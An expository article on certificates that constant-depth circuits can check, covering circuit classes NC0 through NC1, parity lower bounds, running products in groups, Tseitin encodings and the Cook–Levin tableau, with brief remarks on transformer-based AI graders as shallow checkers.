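# Certificates That Constant-Depth Circuits Can Verify

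## Certificates, circuits and depth

In computational complexity theory, a certificate is extra text attached to an answer so that a checker can confirm it. For example, someone who claims that a 600-digit number has a 300-digit factor can attach two numbers whose product is the 600-digit number. The checker can then quickly confirm the claim by multiplying them, without searching for the factor. Textbooks also call a certificate a witness or a proof. An answer without a certificate is a bare answer.

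How much a certificate helps depends on the machine that checks it. The checkers here are constant-depth circuits, very weak machines that take the same small number of steps however long the input is. Such a circuit doesn't have enough steps to retrace a long computation, but it may still be able to confirm the result if the certificate lays out the computation in the right way.

### Circuits and depth

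A Boolean circuit is a network of gates that turns a string of bits into one or more output bits. Wires carry the input bits to the gates and never loop back. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its incoming bits are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate flips its single bit. A circuit with one output bit accepts its input when that bit is 1.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives the standard circuit measures. A circuit's size is the number of gates, and its fan-in is the largest number of wires entering any one gate. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the output.

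A circuit's size measures its total work, and its depth measures how long that work takes when gates run in parallel. A gate cannot produce its output until all its inputs have arrived, so the gates along a path must fire one after another, while gates that do not depend on each other can fire at the same time. Even with unlimited hardware, a circuit needs as many rounds as its depth. Computing the AND of 1,024 bits with two-input gates takes 1,023 gates whether they form a chain or a balanced tree, but the chain has depth 1,023 and the tree has depth 10. A single gate with 1,024 inputs computes the same function at depth 1.

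Some computations are harder to do in small depth. Bipartite matching asks whether n men and n women can all be paired off when each is willing to date only some of the others. Introductory courses teach an algorithm that solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n. Whether a machine with polynomially many parallel processors could solve it in time polynomial in log n was an open question from the 1980s until June 2026, when five researchers posted a proof that it can. Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, called the proof credible but said it still had to stand up. Small circuits for the problem had been known to exist for decades, so the open question was about their depth.

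### Families of circuits

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a circuit family, with one circuit for each input length n. Size and depth are then functions of n, and a complexity class is a collection of problems whose circuits stay within some limit as n grows. "Polynomial size" means that the number of gates is at most some fixed power of n. "Constant depth" means that one number bounds the depth of every circuit in the family.

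Constant depth restricts what circuits can compute only if their size is also limited. For any input length n, a circuit can use one AND gate for each string it should accept and join these gates with a single OR gate. This takes three layers, counting the NOT gates, and works for any problem. However, the circuit's size may be exponential in n, as Beyersdorff, Datta and colleagues (2013) point out in *Verifying Proofs in Constant Depth*.

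A theorem about a class therefore never settles what a particular machine can do at a particular size. Real language models, for instance, have a fixed maximum input length, and Kolaitis and Sengupta treat the theory's unlimited input length as a useful abstraction. The theorems describe what happens as inputs get longer while the number of steps stays fixed.

A circuit family can contain an unrelated circuit for every n, with no procedure for finding them. In a uniform family, some simple procedure must generate the circuit from n. Beyersdorff and colleagues prove their impossibility results for arbitrary families and, unless they state otherwise, make their own constructions uniform, which makes both kinds of result stronger.

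### NC0, AC0, TC0 and NC1

The later arguments use four classes, all of polynomial size.

| Class | Gates | Fan-in | Depth | Example problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NC0 | AND, OR, NOT | constant | constant | Mark each position at which two n-bit strings agree |
| AC0 | AND, OR, NOT | unlimited | constant | Decide whether two n-bit strings are equal |
| TC0 | AND, OR, NOT, majority | unlimited | constant | Decide whether two n-bit strings agree at more than half of their positions |
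| NC1 | AND, OR, NOT | constant | proportional to log n | Decide whether n shuffles, one after another, return five cards to their starting order |

In an NC0 circuit, each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits. With two-input gates and depth 3, for example, an output bit can depend on at most eight input bits, however long the string is. NC0 circuits can compare two strings position by position, since each comparison involves two bits, but they cannot decide whether the whole strings are equal, because that answer depends on every bit.

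AC0 lifts the limit on fan-in, so a circuit for equality can use one AND gate to combine all n comparisons. The full circuit has depth 4 and 5n + 1 gates. However, AC0 circuits cannot count. In particular, no constant-depth, polynomial-size circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can replace a majority gate, which outputs 1 when more than half of its input bits are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta credit this theorem to Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984), and the same line of work covers parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). TC0 adds majority gates to AC0, which allows its circuits to sort and multiply numbers.

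NC1 circuits again use small gates, but their depth can grow with log n. In the card problem, a circuit can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, until one shuffle remains. Combining two shuffles of five cards is a lookup in a table of fixed size, so each round has constant depth, and 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds. Majority gates give no obvious shortcut, because the order of the shuffles matters and counting how often each one occurs is not enough.

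The classes sit inside one another as follows, where ⊊ means "is strictly smaller than" and ⊆ allows the two to be equal:

NC0 ⊊ AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ P

P, defined more fully below, is the class of problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Equality is in AC0 but not in NC0, and majority is in TC0 but not in AC0. TC0 lies inside NC1 because two-input gates can compute a majority in depth proportional to log n. Replacing every majority gate in a constant-depth circuit with such a subcircuit, and every wide AND or OR gate with a balanced tree of two-input gates, multiplies the depth by at most a factor proportional to log n.

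Nobody has proved that NC1 is larger than TC0, though *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a paper on training language models whose hardness results rest on assumptions of this kind, describes the separation as widely believed. The paper's candidate problems for proving it include composition in "non-solvable" groups, a technical property that the shuffles of five cards have and the shuffles of four cards lack. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is even open whether TC0 equals P. Claims that a TC0 checker cannot do something are therefore mostly conjectures, though well-supported ones, while the matching claims about AC0 checkers are often theorems.

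### Certificates, provers and checkers

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, with lines, called edges, joining some of them. A three-colouring gives each vertex one of three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. In a ring of five vertices, A to E, each vertex is joined to the next and E is joined back to A. Somebody claims that this ring has a three-colouring.

The answer is "yes", and a certificate for it is the list of colours: A red, B green, C red, D green, E blue. The prover is whoever produces the answer and the certificate. The prover is not trusted, and may be careless, mistaken or lying. The checker is the circuit or algorithm that reads the graph and the list and then accepts or rejects. Here it compares the colours at the two ends of each of the five edges.

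A system of certificates must be complete and sound. Completeness means that every true claim has a certificate that the checker accepts. Colouring meets this condition because a three-colourable graph has, by definition, a list of colours that passes. Soundness means that no certificate makes the checker accept a false claim. For example, if we add a sixth vertex F in the middle of the ring and join it to the other five, the claim that the graph is three-colourable becomes false. F uses one colour, which leaves two for the ring, and two colours cannot alternate around a ring of odd length. The checker finds an edge with matching ends in every one of the 729 ways a prover could give three colours to the six vertices.

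A checker needs to be both complete and sound, because one that accepts everything is complete and one that rejects everything is sound. A rejected certificate doesn't show that the claim is false. If the prover colours the original ring incorrectly, for example, the checker rejects even though the claim is true. For checkers that use randomness, the usual definition of soundness allows a false claim to be accepted with some small probability.

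Some papers state the same two conditions in another form, which goes back to Cook and Reckhow in 1979. Beyersdorff and colleagues use it for circuits. Their circuit reads a proof and outputs the statement it establishes, instead of a verdict like the checker above. Soundness then means that every output is a true statement, and completeness means that every true statement is the output for some proof. In the colouring example, the circuit would read a graph and a list of colours. If the list is a valid colouring, it outputs the graph. Otherwise, it outputs a default that can always be coloured, such as the graph with no edges.

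### P and NP

Certificates also give the quickest definition of the two best-known classes in the subject. A problem is in NP if there is a polynomial-time checker V and a polynomial p such that, for every input x,

the answer for x is "yes" exactly when some certificate w, of length at most p(length of x), makes V accept x and w together.

The "exactly when" includes both completeness, in one direction, and soundness, in the other. The length limit keeps the certificate from growing out of proportion to the question. P is the special case in which the checker can work out the answer from x alone, with an empty certificate, so every problem in P is also in NP. Three-colouring is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in P.

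The definition provides certificates for "yes" answers but not for "no" answers. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* gives the example of the travelling-salesman problem, the search for the shortest round trip through a set of places. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. Anyone with the data could confirm that a tour of that length exists by checking the itinerary and adding up the distances. Researchers did not prove until May 2004 that no shorter tour exists, and the computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single machine.

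Whether P equals NP is still open, although several AI-produced results from the autumn of 2026 sound close to settling it. In October OpenAI and Anthropic announced faster algorithms for 3-SAT, a standard NP problem about satisfying a list of short conditions. These would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow every 3-SAT algorithm must be, but they do not run in polynomial time. In November Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on his blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explained that the result does not carry over to P versus NP because algebraic circuits could be much weaker than Boolean ones, so a limit on algebraic circuits need not apply to Boolean circuits.

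### A checker of fixed depth

NP allows the checker polynomial time, which is enough for long chains of steps, but the colouring checker doesn't need them. For each pair of vertices, a small subcircuit reads five bits: one for whether an edge joins the pair, and a two-bit colour code for each vertex. It flags a conflict if there is an edge and the codes match. A test like this, which reads a constant number of places in the input and the certificate, is called a local check. One wide AND gate then confirms that no pair has a conflict and that every code stands for a real colour. The whole circuit is six gates deep for any number of vertices, although it has about six million gates for 1,000 vertices. Three-colouring thus has an AC0 checker, though no polynomial-time algorithm is known for deciding it without a certificate.

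Other claims are harder to check. The two factors of a 600-digit number are a good certificate for a polynomial-time checker, but an AC0 circuit cannot use them as they stand, because confirming a product is as hard as counting. With the shuffled cards, it is not even obvious what a prover would attach, since the claim is only that a long process comes out a certain way. In general, when a fixed-depth checker cannot confirm an answer by itself, what must the prover add so that it can?

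People have begun to ask what AI graders can verify because AI models already check the work of other AI models. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's paper describes its formal proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis as "written by AI models and reviewed by other instances of the same models". These models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. Under the usual assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that gives its verdict in a single pass amounts to a TC0 circuit, so a grader that judges this way is a constant-depth checker.

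## Checking a bare answer, and checking an answer with its working

A circuit that can check a bare yes/no answer can also solve the problem. Suppose a checker receives a string x and the claim "yes, x has the property", with nothing else attached. If the checker is complete and sound, it accepts exactly when x has the property. Fixing the claim at "yes" therefore gives a circuit that decides the property and is no deeper or larger than the checker. So if no AC0 circuits can decide a property, no AC0 circuits can check a bare "yes" either, and the same holds for TC0.

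The argument also covers questions with a small number of possible answers. If there are sixty, a solver can run sixty copies of the checker in parallel, one for each answer, and output the answer whose copy accepts. This adds only a few layers. Randomness doesn't help either. If a randomised checker errs on each n-bit input with probability below 1 in 2^n, some single string of random bits makes it correct on all 2^n inputs, and that string can be built into the circuit. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the point to AI graders, arguing that if a model supplies only its conclusion, any shallow verifier of that conclusion would also be a shallow solver.

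The argument fails when there are too many possible answers to try. A graph with 1,000 vertices has 3^1000 possible colourings, and no circuit of reasonable size can hold a copy of the checker for each one. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaws and Sudoku as examples of NP problems. A completed Sudoku grid is both an answer and a certificate. For each row and each symbol, an OR gate can check whether the symbol appears in the row. Other OR gates do the same for columns and boxes, and one AND gate checks that every symbol was found and that the grid matches the printed clues.

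An answer, however long, is its own certificate only if the checker can directly test what makes it correct. The tour of Sweden, for example, did not certify that it was the shortest. When the answer is the outcome of a long computation, such as the final order of a shuffled deck, the prover also has to supply some of the computation.

### Parity from the bare answer

A string x₁ … xₙ has parity 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s. One simple kind of checker for this property is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF), which is an AND of clauses. Each clause is an OR of literals, and a literal is a variable or its negation. *CNF Encodings of Parity* (Emdin, Kulikov and colleagues, 2022) gives a short proof that a CNF for parity needs 2^(n−1) clauses.

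A clause is false only when all its literals are false, and the CNF rejects a string when at least one clause is false. If some clause left out the variable x₅, we could choose values for the other variables that make the clause false, and the CNF would reject the string whether x₅ is 0 or 1. But flipping x₅ flips the parity, so one of these two strings has parity 1 and the CNF should accept it. Every clause must therefore contain all n variables, so it rejects exactly one string. Half of the 2^n strings have parity 0, so the CNF needs 2^(n−1) clauses to reject them all, which is 128 clauses for 8 bits and about 9.2 × 10^18 for 64 bits.

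### Parity with the working

The CNF can be much smaller if the prover supplies the running parities. Let yᵢ be the parity of the first i bits. The certificate is the list y₁ … yₙ, and the checker confirms that y₁ equals x₁, that each later entry follows from the one before it and the next bit, and that yₙ is 1. For a single step, let p be the previous running parity, x the next bit and q the new running parity. Four of the eight combinations of p, x and q are wrong, so four clauses, one for each wrong combination, check the step.

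| Clause | Combination it rules out |
|---|---|
| (p ∨ x ∨ ¬q) | p = 0, x = 0, q = 1 |
| (p ∨ ¬x ∨ q) | p = 0, x = 1, q = 0 |
| (¬p ∨ x ∨ q) | p = 1, x = 0, q = 0 |
| (¬p ∨ ¬x ∨ ¬q) | p = 1, x = 1, q = 1 |

Two clauses check that y₁ equals x₁, each of the n−1 later steps takes four, and one more clause requires yₙ to be 1. The total is 4n−1 clauses, or 31 for 8 bits and 255 for 64 bits, and no clause has more than three literals. This total cannot be reduced much, because Emdin and colleagues prove that a CNF for parity needs at least 3n−9 clauses whatever extra bits the prover supplies.

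A correct list satisfies every clause, so the system is complete. It is also sound, because if every clause holds, then y₁ is correct, so y₂ is correct, and so on up to yₙ, which must be the true parity. In the following forgery, a prover claims parity 1 for a string with four 1s.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
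| True running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forged running parity | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The forged list ends in 1, as the claim requires, and steps 7 and 8 are consistent with the entries before them. At step 6, however, p, x and q are all 1, which makes the fourth clause in the table above false. The prover can move the mistake to another position but cannot remove it, because a list without mistakes ends in 0. The AND gate has to cover every clause, because the other 30 all hold and a checker that tested a few at random would probably miss the forgery.

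A prover can also record fewer running parities, but each check then covers a whole block of bits and takes more work. Suppose the prover records s of them at even intervals and omits the last, which must be 1. For 64 bits, the number of clauses changes with s as follows.

| Running parities recorded | Bits in each block | Clauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 9.2 × 10^18 |
| 1 | 32 | 8.6 × 10^9 |
| 3 | 16 | 393,216 |
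| 7 | 8 | 3,584 |
| 15 | 4 | 480 |
| 63 | 1 | 252 |

Emdin and colleagues prove that this trade-off is nearly optimal, because with s extra bits of any kind, the number of clauses is at least proportional to (s+1)/n × 2^(n/(s+1)). To keep the number of clauses polynomial, the prover can skip only O(log n) bits between entries.

### Parity at any constant depth

A constant-depth circuit with more layers than an AND of clauses can do better, for example by trying every possible certificate. With seven recorded parities, a 64-bit string has 2^7 = 128 possible certificates. The circuit can give each certificate its own AND gate, share the 3,584 clauses among these gates, and finish with an OR gate that outputs 1 if any certificate passes. It then computes the parity of 64 bits with about 3,700 gates and without a prover. For 1,024 bits, however, the same design needs about 61 billion gates, even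 with the best spacing of the recorded parities, whereas checking the full list of running parities takes 4,095 clauses.

This growth occurs at every constant depth. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (2026) credits Ajtai (1983) and Furst, Saxe and Sipser (1984) with the proof that constant-depth circuits of polynomial size cannot compute parity. Håstad later showed that a depth-d circuit for parity needs at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))) gates, where c is a positive constant that depends on d. Circuits of roughly this size can compute parity, so the exponent is right up to the constant. The exponent grows like the square root of n at depth 3 and like the fourth root at depth 5. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a proof of this bound in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

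The standard proof removes the layers one at a time. Each round fixes most of the remaining input bits at random and leaves the others free. A wide OR gate then almost certainly receives a 1 and becomes constant. The narrow gates that survive near the inputs depend on so few free bits that a small AND of ORs can usually be replaced by a small OR of ANDs. Two neighbouring layers then contain the same type of gate and merge into one. Parity does not simplify in this way, because the parity of the whole string is still the parity of the free bits, possibly flipped. After d−2 rounds only two layers remain, and the clause-counting argument applies to the bits that are still free.

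The result also holds on average over uniformly random strings. He and colleagues cite a later theorem of Håstad's that a polynomial-size, constant-depth circuit gets the parity right with a probability that exceeds one half by an amount that shrinks almost exponentially in n. On long strings, an AC0 checker that sees the claimed parity but no working therefore does almost no better than guessing at random.

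For decades, no explicit function had a stronger lower bound than parity's. Li and Zhong (2026) describe in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* how OpenAI improved the bound at depth 3 in 2026 and Chukhin then extended the improvement to every fixed depth. They raise the exponent from n^(1/(d−1)) to (n log n)^(1/(d−1)), up to constants, for three functions in P.

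### Running products

Parity is the simplest case of a running product in a group. A finite group is a finite set of reversible operations in which doing one operation after another gives an operation in the set. The word problem for a group is to compute the product of a sequence g₁, g₂, …, gₙ of its elements. The certificate is the list of running products h₁, h₂, …, hₙ, where h₁ = g₁ and each later hᵢ is hᵢ₋₁ followed by gᵢ. Beyersdorff and colleagues use the same list for checkers weaker than AC0, and obtain parity as the case of a group with two elements.

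One important example is A5, the group of the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. Six bits are enough to encode an element, so each step of the check reads 18 bits and compares them with a fixed table, however long the sequence is. One AND gate combines the results of all the steps. A sequence of 1,000 elements needs a certificate of 6,000 bits.

A TC0 circuit can compute parity without help, since it can count the 1s. Counting also works for any group in which the order of the operations doesn't matter. For example, to add up 1,000 durations on a 60-minute clock, a circuit can count how often each duration occurs. The group A5 also has 60 elements, but its order of operations matters, and nobody knows a TC0 circuit that finds the product of a sequence of its elements. Barrington proved in 1989 that any problem in NC1 can be rewritten as a word problem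 over A5, with each element of the sequence depending on a single input bit. A TC0 circuit for A5 would therefore make TC0 equal to NC1.

He and colleagues, who also test trained transformers on this problem, show how little a TC0 circuit could do if the two classes differ. If TC0 circuits cannot solve the word problem for A5 at any large length, then the chance that such a circuit outputs the right product of a random sequence is at most 1/60, the same as random guessing, plus a term smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. With all 120 shuffles, a circuit can count the odd shuffles to learn whether the product is odd or even, which halves the candidates and raises the chance from 1/120 to 1/60.

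### Carries

In arithmetic, the working consists of carries. When two binary numbers are added, each digit of the sum is the parity of the two digits above it and the incoming carry, and the outgoing carry is 1 when at least two of those three bits are 1. A checker that has the carries can test each column separately. AC0 circuits can add two numbers without being given the carries, but they cannot multiply them.

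Multiplication is harder because it can count. To count the 1s in the string 1011, pad the digits with zeros to get 1000101, and multiply by 1010101:

1000101 × 1010101 = 1010203020201

The middle pair of digits in the product, 03, is the number of 1s. The same method works in binary with wider gaps, so an AC0 circuit for multiplication would give an AC0 circuit for parity, and no such circuit exists.

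This is why the factors of a 600-digit number are not enough for an AC0 checker. The prover can fix this by writing out the long multiplication. Each factor has about 1,000 bits, so there are about 1,000 running totals of 2,000 bits each, plus about one carry for each bit of those totals. The certificate grows from 2,000 bits to about four million, but each check reads only a few bits.

### Recording every gate

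The same method works for any circuit. The running parities are the outputs of a chain of gates that each take the parity of two bits, and a prover can record the output of every gate in other circuits too. This is the idea of Tseitin's transformation, which Emdin and colleagues illustrate with a circuit for the parity of 12 bits. It introduces one new variable for each gate and a few clauses that tie the variable to the gate's inputs. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and output g, the clauses are

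(¬g ∨ a), (¬g ∨ b) and (g ∨ ¬a ∨ ¬b).

An OR gate also needs three clauses, and a NOT gate needs two. One more clause requires the circuit's output to be 1. A circuit with S gates of this kind therefore has a certificate of S bits, and the checker needs at most 3S + 1 clauses.

The system is sound because a wrong value in the certificate always makes some clause false. If the gates are listed so that each one comes after the gates that feed it, the first gate with a wrong value has correct inputs. Its recorded output is inconsistent with those inputs, so one of its clauses is false. The checker has the same few layers however deep the original circuit is.

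Any polynomial-time computation can be certified this way. According to *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) that runs for T steps has an equivalent circuit whose number of gates is at most proportional to T log T. Every correct answer to a problem in P therefore has a polynomial-length certificate that an AC0 checker can confirm. For a "no" answer, the last clause requires the output to be 0 instead of 1. For a problem in NP, the prover supplies the usual certificate w and then the value of every gate in the circuit that checks w. The prover can also record the successive states of the Turing machine without building a circuit.

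### What is proved and what is assumed

All of these certificates are complete and sound regardless of any unproved conjecture. Whether the checker needs them is an open question in general, but parity settles it for AC0 checkers. They cannot confirm a bare parity, but they can confirm one that comes with its running parities.

No one has proved such a theorem about TC0 checkers for any problem in NP, or even in NEXP, which is defined like NP but allows exponential time. *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) gives Williams's theorem that NEXP is not contained in ACC0 as the best explicit lower bound. ACC0 circuits are AC0 circuits with added gates that count modulo a fixed number, and TC0 circuits can do everything ACC0 circuits can. *Simple general magnification of circuit lower bounds* (2025) lists the claim that NEXP is not contained in NC1 as unproved.

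Lower bounds for circuits of unlimited depth are weaker still. Li and Zhong put the best proven bound for an explicit function at about 3.1n two-input gates, and mention a preprint that reports 3.5n. An OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication from November 2026 may contain a larger bound. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams noticed that the preprint proves any circuit for finding duplicates in a list needs at least n(log n)^a gates, for some positive constant a. The proof had not been peer-reviewed when the article appeared. Even if the proof is correct, the bound is far below the superpolynomial one that would separate P from NP.

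The belief that a TC0 checker needs the working rests on an assumption, and harder problems need weaker assumptions. For products in A5, the assumption is that TC0 differs from NC1. For the hardest problems in P, it is enough that TC0 differs from P. For the bare claim that a graph has a three-colouring, it is enough that some problem in NP lies outside TC0, which could be true even if TC0 equalled NC1. If TC0 equalled P, a TC0 checker could confirm any polynomial-time result from the bare answer.

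### Who does the work

The prover has to carry out the computation. For a problem in P, this means evaluating a polynomial-size circuit once and writing down each gate's output. For a problem in NP, the prover must also find the witness w, which may take exponential time, and the certificate does not shorten this search.

A constant-depth prover could not produce this record for a problem that constant-depth circuits cannot solve, because the last entry of the record is the answer. He and colleagues prove a more general version for language models that write a chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and no shallow circuit gets more than 50%. Then the distribution of chains that any shallow circuit writes must differ from the model's own by at least 0.4 in total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and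 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

However, the prover can fill in all the running products in a number of rounds proportional to log n, rather than n, by combining elements in pairs, as in the card problem. The theorem rules out only a constant number of rounds.

The checker saves depth but not total work. For a circuit with S gates, checking the recorded values takes up to 3S + 1 clauses, which is more gates than evaluating the circuit again. The same is true of parity. Emdin and colleagues cite a theorem by Morizumi that the smallest circuit of unlimited depth for the parity of n bits, built from any two-input gates except those that compute parity or its negation, has 3(n−1) gates, whether or not a prover supplies extra bits. The running parities therefore don't help a computer that evaluates one gate at a time, but a circuit with many gates and few layers needs them once the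 string is long enough.

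## The Cook–Levin tableau as a record checked in small windows

A prover needs a circuit before it can record gate values. Most computations are written as programs, though, and a prover can certify a program's run directly by writing down the machine's whole state after every step. This table, with one row for each moment of the run, is called a tableau and comes from the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem. Cook's 1971 paper *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* showed how to rewrite every problem in NP as a question about a logical formula, and Leonid Levin published a similar result in 1973. Cook asked whether every assignment of true and false makes the formula true, whereas textbooks now ask whether at least one does, which is the satisfiability problem, or SAT.

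### Rows, head and borders

A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that stands on one cell, and a finite set of states. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a fixed list of rules. The matching rule gives the symbol to write, whether the head moves one cell left or right, and the next state.

The machine below finds the parity of a string. It moves right and keeps the running parity in its state. At the first blank cell, shown as a dot, it steps left and halts in state "yes" if the number of 1s is odd and "no" if it is even.

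| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 0 | right | even |
| even | 1 | 1 | right | odd |
| odd | 0 | 0 | right | odd |
| odd | 1 | 1 | right | even |
| even | · | · | left | no |
| odd | · | · | left | yes |

A configuration consists of the tape contents, the head position and the state, which are everything the machine needs to continue. The prover encodes it as one row of symbols by writing out the tape and inserting the state's name just to the left of the cell under the head, so the name also marks the head's position. A # marks each end of the row.

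For a run of T steps, the University of Calgary's *The Cook-Levin Theorem* uses T + 1 rows and T + 4 columns. The head starts on the first cell and cannot get past cell T + 1, so each row needs T + 1 tape symbols, one state and two borders. The parity machine takes four steps on three bits, so its table has 5 rows and 8 columns. This is its run on 101.

| Row | Col 0 | Col 1 | Col 2 | Col 3 | Col 4 | Col 5 | Col 6 | Col 7 |
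|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | # | even | 1 | 0 | 1 | · | · | # |
| 1 | # | 1 | odd | 0 | 1 | · | · | # |
| 2 | # | 1 | 0 | odd | 1 | · | · | # |
| 3 | # | 1 | 0 | 1 | even | · | · | # |
| 4 | # | 1 | 0 | no | 1 | · | · | # |

To confirm a "yes", a checker must verify that the top row holds the starting state followed by the actual input, that the bottom row contains "yes", and that each row follows from the one above it. If the machine halts before the table ends, its last configuration repeats.

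### Why small windows are enough

In one step, a Turing machine changes at most three neighbouring symbols of its row: the state and the symbols on either side of it. The rest stay the same, so a checker can compare consecutive rows using windows two rows high and three columns wide.

A window is legal if it can occur in two successive rows when the machine takes a step. For example, the window with top row 1, even, · and bottom row no, 1, · is legal because the machine moves left and enters state "no" when it reads a blank in state "even". Kalyanasundaram (2010), in *Cook-Levin Theorem*, sorts all legal windows of any machine into 13 patterns by the position of the state in the top row. The list of legal windows depends on the machine's rules, and its length is the same for every input.

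If a row is a valid configuration with its state in column j, and every window between this row and the next is legal, then the next row is the machine's next configuration.

- Take a tape symbol in any column at least two away from j. The window centred on it has no state in its top row. In a genuine step, the middle symbol of such a window cannot change, so the symbol below it is the same.
- Take the window centred on column j. Its top row shows the state, the symbol under the head and the symbol on the other side. A legal window has the result of one of the machine's moves below them, and this fixes the new symbols in columns j−1, j and j+1.
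- The borders never change in a genuine step, so a legal window with a # at its edge has a # below it.

Together these cases cover every column. The checker compares the top row with the input, so each later row is correct in turn, as with the running parities. If the bottom row contains "yes", the machine accepts.

Windows two columns wide would not be enough. Suppose a machine can enter its accepting state r by moving left and, on reading b, also by moving right. A prover could then write a, b, c in one row and a, r, c in the next, with no head nearby. The pair a, b above a, r occurs in a real step when the head comes in from the right, and the pair b, c above r, c occurs when the head has just moved right from b. Both pairs pass, although no step of the machine produced the accepting state. A window three columns wide fails because b changes with no head beside it.

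### A forged cell

The string 101 has an even number of 1s, so a prover who claims parity 1 has to cheat. The smallest change is to replace "no" in the bottom row with "yes". Three windows contain that cell.

| Columns | Row 3 | Forged row 4 | Legal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, yes | yes |
| 2–4 | 0, 1, even | 0, yes, 1 | no |
| 3–5 | 1, even, · | yes, 1, · | no |

The first window passes because its top row shows no state, so the head could be just outside the window in the state "odd", about to step left into "yes". The other two windows fail because they show that the state was "even", and no rule leads from "even" to "yes". They are the only two of the table's 24 windows that fail.

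As with the running parities, the prover can only move the mistake to another step. Changing "even" to "odd" in row 3 makes the last step correct, but then the step from row 2 fails, because the machine reads a 1 in the state "odd" and should switch to "even".

A different forgery passes every window check. The prover runs the machine honestly on 001 and submits that table. All 24 windows are legal, and the table ends in "yes" because 001 has parity 1. The only fault is in the top row, where the first bit of the string is 0 instead of 1. The comparison with the input is the only test of whether the table is for the right string.

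### From windows to clauses

To turn these tests into clauses, the prover writes each cell as a group of bits, where c(i, j, s) is 1 if the cell in row i and column j holds the symbol s. The parity machine uses eight symbols (0, 1, the blank, # and four states), so its 40 cells become 320 bits. MIT OpenCourseWare's *18.404/6.840 Lecture 16* (2020) builds the formula from four parts.

The first part requires each cell to hold exactly one symbol. For each cell, one clause with eight literals ensures that it holds at least one symbol, and 28 clauses with two literals, one for each pair of symbols, ensure that it holds at most one, for a total of 29 clauses.

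The second part fixes the top row. The cell for the second input bit x₂ is in column 3, so the clauses (¬x₂ ∨ c(0, 3, 1)) and (x₂ ∨ c(0, 3, 0)) make that cell hold the value of x₂. Each top-row cell that does not depend on the input needs only one clause.

The third part covers the windows, with one clause for each illegal way of filling each window. The clause that catches the forgery in columns 3–5 is

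(¬c(3, 3, 1) ∨ ¬c(3, 4, even) ∨ ¬c(3, 5, ·) ∨ ¬c(4, 3, yes) ∨ ¬c(4, 4, 1) ∨ ¬c(4, 5, ·)).

In the forged table, these six cells hold exactly the symbols named, so every literal is false and the clause fails. Six cells with eight possible symbols each can be filled in 8^6 = 262,144 ways, so no window needs more clauses than that. The encoding is wasteful, but this bound does not grow with the input.

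The last part is a single clause, the OR of c(4, j, yes) over all columns j. It is the only clause that gets longer as the table gets wider. University of Illinois Chicago's *Lecture 5* (2025) gives the usual way to shorten clauses. The clause (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ z) and (¬z ∨ c ∨ d), where z is an extra bit that the prover supplies. A clause with k literals becomes k − 2 clauses with three literals each, using k − 3 extra bits. After this, the whole check is a 3CNF, an AND of tests that read at most three bits each.

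Putting the state into the row also removes the need for clauses that prevent the head from being in two places at once. *The Cook-Levin Theorem* (Hadzilacos, 2025) uses separate variables for the state, the head position and the tape, so its formula needs one such clause for each pair of positions at each step, or about 500 million for a run of 1,000 steps. The tableau doesn't need them because its top row has one head and legal windows never create a second one.

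Two groups have checked the theorem with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a proof. Gäher and Kunze (2021), in *Mechanising Complexity Theory*, wrote their programs in a small functional language, where running times are easier to verify. One step in that language can affect distant parts of the program, so they could not build a tableau from it directly. They first translated the programs into one-tape Turing machines, which change only a constant amount of data per step, and built the tableau from those.

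### Every NP claim has an AC0 checker

For a problem in NP, the machine in the tableau is the polynomial-time checker V, which reads the question x and the witness w. The top row must contain x exactly, but the cells for w may hold any bits. If a table passes, V accepts x with some w, so the claim is true by the definition of NP. A prover who knows a suitable w can run V and write down the table. Lecture notes usually get the same effect with a nondeterministic machine, which has a choice of moves at some steps, so more windows are legal.

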